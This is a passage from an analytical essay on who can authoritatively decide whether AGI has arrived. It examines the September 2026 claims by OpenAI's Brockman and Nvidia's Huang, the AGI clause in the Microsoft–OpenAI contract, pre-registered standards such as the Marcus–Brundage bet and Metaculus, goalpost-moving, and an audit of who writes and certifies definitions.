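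The claim about recombination is harder to judge because it can mean two things. It may mean that models put known techniques together in new ways, which could be true of every one of these proofs. A proof checker such as Lean confirms only that each step follows from the last, so specialists would have to read the proofs to find out whether any of the ideas are new. But much of the best human mathematics also combines known techniques in new ways, so this would not distinguish models from mathematicians. The claim may instead mean that models *only* recombine and must therefore fail at truly new problems, which is how Johnson describes the "stochastic parrot" objection, but that prediction has failed in mathematics.

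For Chen and colleagues, the results are third-level evidence, which they had said was unnecessary. But the evidence comes from only one field, where a program can check the answers. Proving theorems doesn't show that a system can judge an unreliable news source, and the models were overconfident in tasks like that, where they had no proof checker. The proofs also came from several systems, at least one of them unreleased, so they can't simply be added to the test scores of the models that the public uses.

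The critics also said that models lack lasting goals of their own and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes, and these complaints still stand. People chose the 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Three is a small share, and mathematicians make sign errors too, but the episode does not show that the system can be left to check its own work. Repeating the news-source experiment with the models behind the proofs would test that more directly than having them prove another theorem.

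## Who decides whether the criterion has been met?

Two company executives announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, while philosophers and psychologists were still arguing about what would count as evidence. Nobody had the authority to confirm or reject the announcement.

### Four days in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its launch page lists dozens of benchmark results but doesn't claim that the model has reached AGI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, made that claim at a briefing for reporters. He said people might look back and ask when AGI was created, and "I think it might be about this model". *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he ended with the words quoted in its title. He also told reporters that he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added "I think we're there" (The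 Next Web, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage from The New Stack that the blogger M.G. Siegler quotes.

Brockman had been vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He suggested that the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. It is hard to see what result could count against a claim this loose.

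Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote more bluntly on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe had built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

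Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claim false. The bigger problem is that he had already made it in March. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he said then that "AGI has already been achieved". According to TechSpot, his evidence at the time was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If AGI existed in March, it could not arrive in September unless the standard had changed, and Huang gave no standard in September.

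When Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had earlier praised the model itself. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it impressive and was delighted that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, though he thought the key question was how robust that ability is. Two Australian researchers raised objections in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson criticised OpenAI's other definition of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans it meant, at what, and with which tools and memory. Investors seem to have reacted little, judging by Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO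 Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?") argues that the dispute over AGI would have died down if a system had really crossed the threshold. That would follow if everyone had the same threshold in mind, but they don't, so people could keep disagreeing about a system that met most of the definitions in use.

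### An examination after the verdict

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, which neither executive had done. The comparison is patchy. It uses Astra's own results for the ARC-AGI-3 games but relies on earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a program must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

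In discussing the Navier–Stokes proof, the Society warns that feats by several systems should not be credited to one. This warning also applies to the borrowed entries, although the Society labels them clearly. A newer model does not necessarily match its predecessor's success in the imitation game. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, GPT-5 won a smaller share of its games than the older GPT-4.5, though GPT-5's games were longer.

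Meanwhile, some of the launch figures had been changing. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% by late afternoon and 4.2% again the next day. The FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. (A later version of OpenAI's page lists 87.8% again.) A draft sent to reporters before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, not 99.9%. Not every change helped OpenAI, and Astra's FrontierMath score did not change.

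OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought late changes were normal but wanted companies to say what they had changed.

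None of these corrections is large enough to decide whether Astra is an AGI, but they matter because OpenAI was testing its own model. Outsiders could follow the changes only because an archive had saved the page. They can't repeat the hallucination test, since the model's technical documentation doesn't even give the number of questions.

### When money depended on the answer

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI that lawyers could use for their 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The wording matches OpenAI's charter except that "system" is singular, a useful change because it prevents a group of narrow programs from qualifying together.

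Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and that decision could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights under their partnership. Leaving the decision to OpenAI was the weak point, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have reached AGI once it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) includes the report in his timeline of the AGI clause in the companies' contract, but the figure does not come from either company's announcements.

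| Terms | Standard for AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI |
| Agreement reported for 2023 | Ability to earn about $100 billion in profits | Not public |
| October 2025 | The contractual definition | An independent expert panel, once OpenAI had declared AGI |
| April 2026 | None needed for payments | Nobody |

Accountants can check whether a system has met a profit threshold, but profit is a poor measure of general ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everyone needs, while a system with every human ability would make no profit if its owner gave it away or if competitors drove the price down to cost.

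The 2025 terms gave the decision to a more neutral party, the expert panel. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to favor verification and Microsoft had one to oppose it, so the decision called for an outside judge. The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain how they would apply a phrase like "most economically valuable work".

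The panel's role in the payments lasted six months. On 27 February 2026 the companies said jointly that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the wording about payments that the clause had ended. Brockman's answer at the September briefing supports his inference.

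So when Brockman said "I think we're there", the remark had no consequences for OpenAI under the contract. If the company had said the same thing six months earlier, it would have raised the question of whether to involve the panel.

### Standards fixed in advance

Some people have tried to settle the matter by writing down the conditions before anyone knew which systems would meet them. In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus's post about it, lists ten tasks, which come down to these:

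- follow a new film, and a new novel, well enough to explain the plot and the characters' motives (two tasks);
- write short biographies without invented facts, and legal briefs without invented cases (two tasks);
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description;
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check;
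- with little or no human help, write a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel (three tasks).

Brundage wins the bet if AI can do eight of the tasks. Seven are within the reach of an ordinary person or a competent professional, but even if a system did all seven perfectly, Brundage would still lose unless it also did one that hardly any human can. These terms are unobjectionable for a bet, since both people accepted them, but as a definition of AGI they are stricter than most of the definitions in use.

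The bet has a year left. Formalising proofs looks like the item furthest along, since Astra has done this for the Navier–Stokes proof. The ARC-AGI-3 games provide some evidence on learning video games, but they are much smaller than commercial games. Judging the three prize-level tasks will depend on somebody's taste.

Forecasting sites need conditions that strangers can apply. On Metaculus, people predict when "the first general AI system" will be announced. To count, a single system must meet four conditions. It must also be unified enough, for instance, to explain its answers or report on its progress with a physical task, which rules out a bundle of separate programs.

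| Metaculus condition | Where things stand |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio | The longest games in Jones and Bergen's experiments lasted 15 minutes |
| Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from human-readable instructions | Apparently no published demonstration |
| Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | Leading models have reached the average, but some subjects have faulty answer keys |
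| Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS | Probably within reach, though developers rarely report this benchmark now |

Fixing the conditions in advance stops people from moving them later, but it also keeps any flaws in place. The MMLU condition is one example. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A system that knew virology perfectly would lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong, so it might miss the 75% threshold. A companion question about "weakly general" AI refers to the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest that stopped running after 2019.

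### Have the goalposts moved?

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research and consulting firm Forrester accuses independent critics of raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. Its example is Marcus, who helped write the Hendrycks definition of AGI and then, Forrester complains, shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet.

Marcus did not invent a harder test after seeing the results, because the bet dates from December 2024, ten months before the Hendrycks definition and almost two years before Astra. A milder version of the complaint does hold, because somebody who has published several standards can always point to whichever one remains unmet.

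In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, not only a chess player. When Deep Blue challenged the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought", and said he no longer did.

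That certainly changed the standard after the fact, but the change was correct. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess, so the prediction that only a general mind could play so well was wrong.

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a cleaner case because its designers reported on its defeat themselves. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. A typical item says that the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, and asks what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Answering correctly was supposed to require everyday knowledge about objects, not just patterns in text. By 2019 language models were scoring about 90%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) concluded that the models had succeeded without acquiring common sense in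 general. The team that wrote it included Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had helped to develop the challenge.

The critics who changed their minds in these cases could name something that people do easily and the winning machine could not do. Outsiders can check such a claim, which lets them tell a discovery about a test from an excuse. Walsh's promise about the eight-year-old is a prediction that such tasks exist for Astra, and it becomes an argument once somebody names them. Critics also have a harder job than before. They could answer Deep Blue in one sentence because it had a single skill. A model that does well at unfamiliar games, research mathematics and professional documents leaves them far fewer easy replies, though they can still reasonably point to weaknesses in long-term memory and reliability.

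People can also loosen the criterion. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", a much easier standard to meet than the definition in OpenAI's charter.

### Auditing the judges

If every candidate judge has some stake in the answer, one remedy is to examine the judges along with the definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing this. Its premise is that whoever defines AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived, and that this timing can affect company valuations, regulation and research funding. A usable procedure must treat all definitions alike and identify what each leaves unstated, such as which people "better than the average human" refers to, at which tasks, and under what conditions.

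The least familiar requirement concerns who has authority over the definition. A definition is less fit to be a public standard if its author profits from a particular verdict, even though this doesn't make it false. People would likewise distrust a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Aguilera Briones therefore scores each definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute, then audits who wrote it, who has a material interest, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify that result, and who may revise the definition.

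The paper tests this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on a grid of capability levels, intelligence testing or learning efficiency. The economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and the position that AGI is not a usable concept did not allow one.

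Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the demonstration alone, and says others need to repeat it. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. For learning efficiency, the paper cites a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Systems have since scored far higher, so at least that verdict needs to be reassessed.

The audit questions have aged better than the verdicts. Here they are applied to the judges discussed above.

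| Judge | Who wrote the standard | Who gains from a yes | Can outsiders check? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman and Huang, 2026 | They stated none | OpenAI and Nvidia | No | The speaker |
| The 2025 expert panel | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI | Only by trusting the panel | The two companies |
| ARC Prize | The foundation | Developers with high scores | Mostly, though some games are private | The foundation |
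| The ten-task bet | Marcus and Brundage | Brundage | Yes, apart from matters of taste | Both bettors together |
| Metaculus | The site's question writers | Forecasters who expected it | Yes | The site |

The September announcements do worst on nearly every question. The bet does surprisingly well because the bettors wanted opposite results and had to agree on the wording.

Aguilera Briones wants public institutions to be able to contest, certify and revise definitions they had no part in writing, and calls this capacity "definitional sovereignty". Huxiu voices the underlying complaint, noting that Chinese models are catching up quickly but that China has had no part in defining AGI. But national bodies would have their own interests, and a dozen official definitions would make "AGI" more ambiguous than it is now. Aguilera Briones accepts that several definitions will coexist and aims to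 make the disagreement orderly, arguing that "intelligence" mixes description with approval and that more evidence about machines won't end the argument.

### Asking the researchers

Another possible judge is the research community as a whole. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of that community, reports forecasts that Katja Grace and colleagues collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same team's survey a year earlier, the date for a 50% chance was 2060.

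Researchers who were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation gave a much later date, 2116. The two questions are nearly equivalent, since an occupation consists of tasks and both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by employers. The change of wording therefore moved the forecast by 69 years, far more than the gap between most optimists and sceptics about AI.

For a report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Both surveys asked for predictions, and both predate Astra and the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so opinions have probably shifted since. Even an up-to-date poll on whether AGI had arrived would mostly measure which definition each researcher preferred,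 unless the question defined AGI.

### Should people drop the word?

Information Age reports that Altman now calls AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". This view is convenient for OpenAI, which no longer has a contract that depends on the term, but independent critics have said much the same. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating “AGI” as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who want quite different things appear to share a goal. They want researchers to state specific goals. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of capability brings sudden economic effects, so a declaration that AGI has arrived would not give businesses or governments a reason to do anything in particular.

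Events in 2026 lend this some support. OpenAI and Microsoft had more at stake in the definition than anyone, and they replaced it with a date and a cap. OpenAI also used a narrower standard for Astra's release. It delayed the model and restricted its most advanced abilities because Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which meant it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Applying this threshold did not require anyone to decide whether Astra was an AGI.

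However, narrow thresholds cover only the dangerous or valuable abilities that people thought to list, and the point of asking about generality is to find out how a system will handle work that nobody listed. An employer deciding whether to retrain staff wants to know whether the same system could soon do the new jobs as well. People who drop the word "AGI" will need another name for that property, and they will still have to choose a set of tasks, a comparison group, a pass mark and somebody to apply them.
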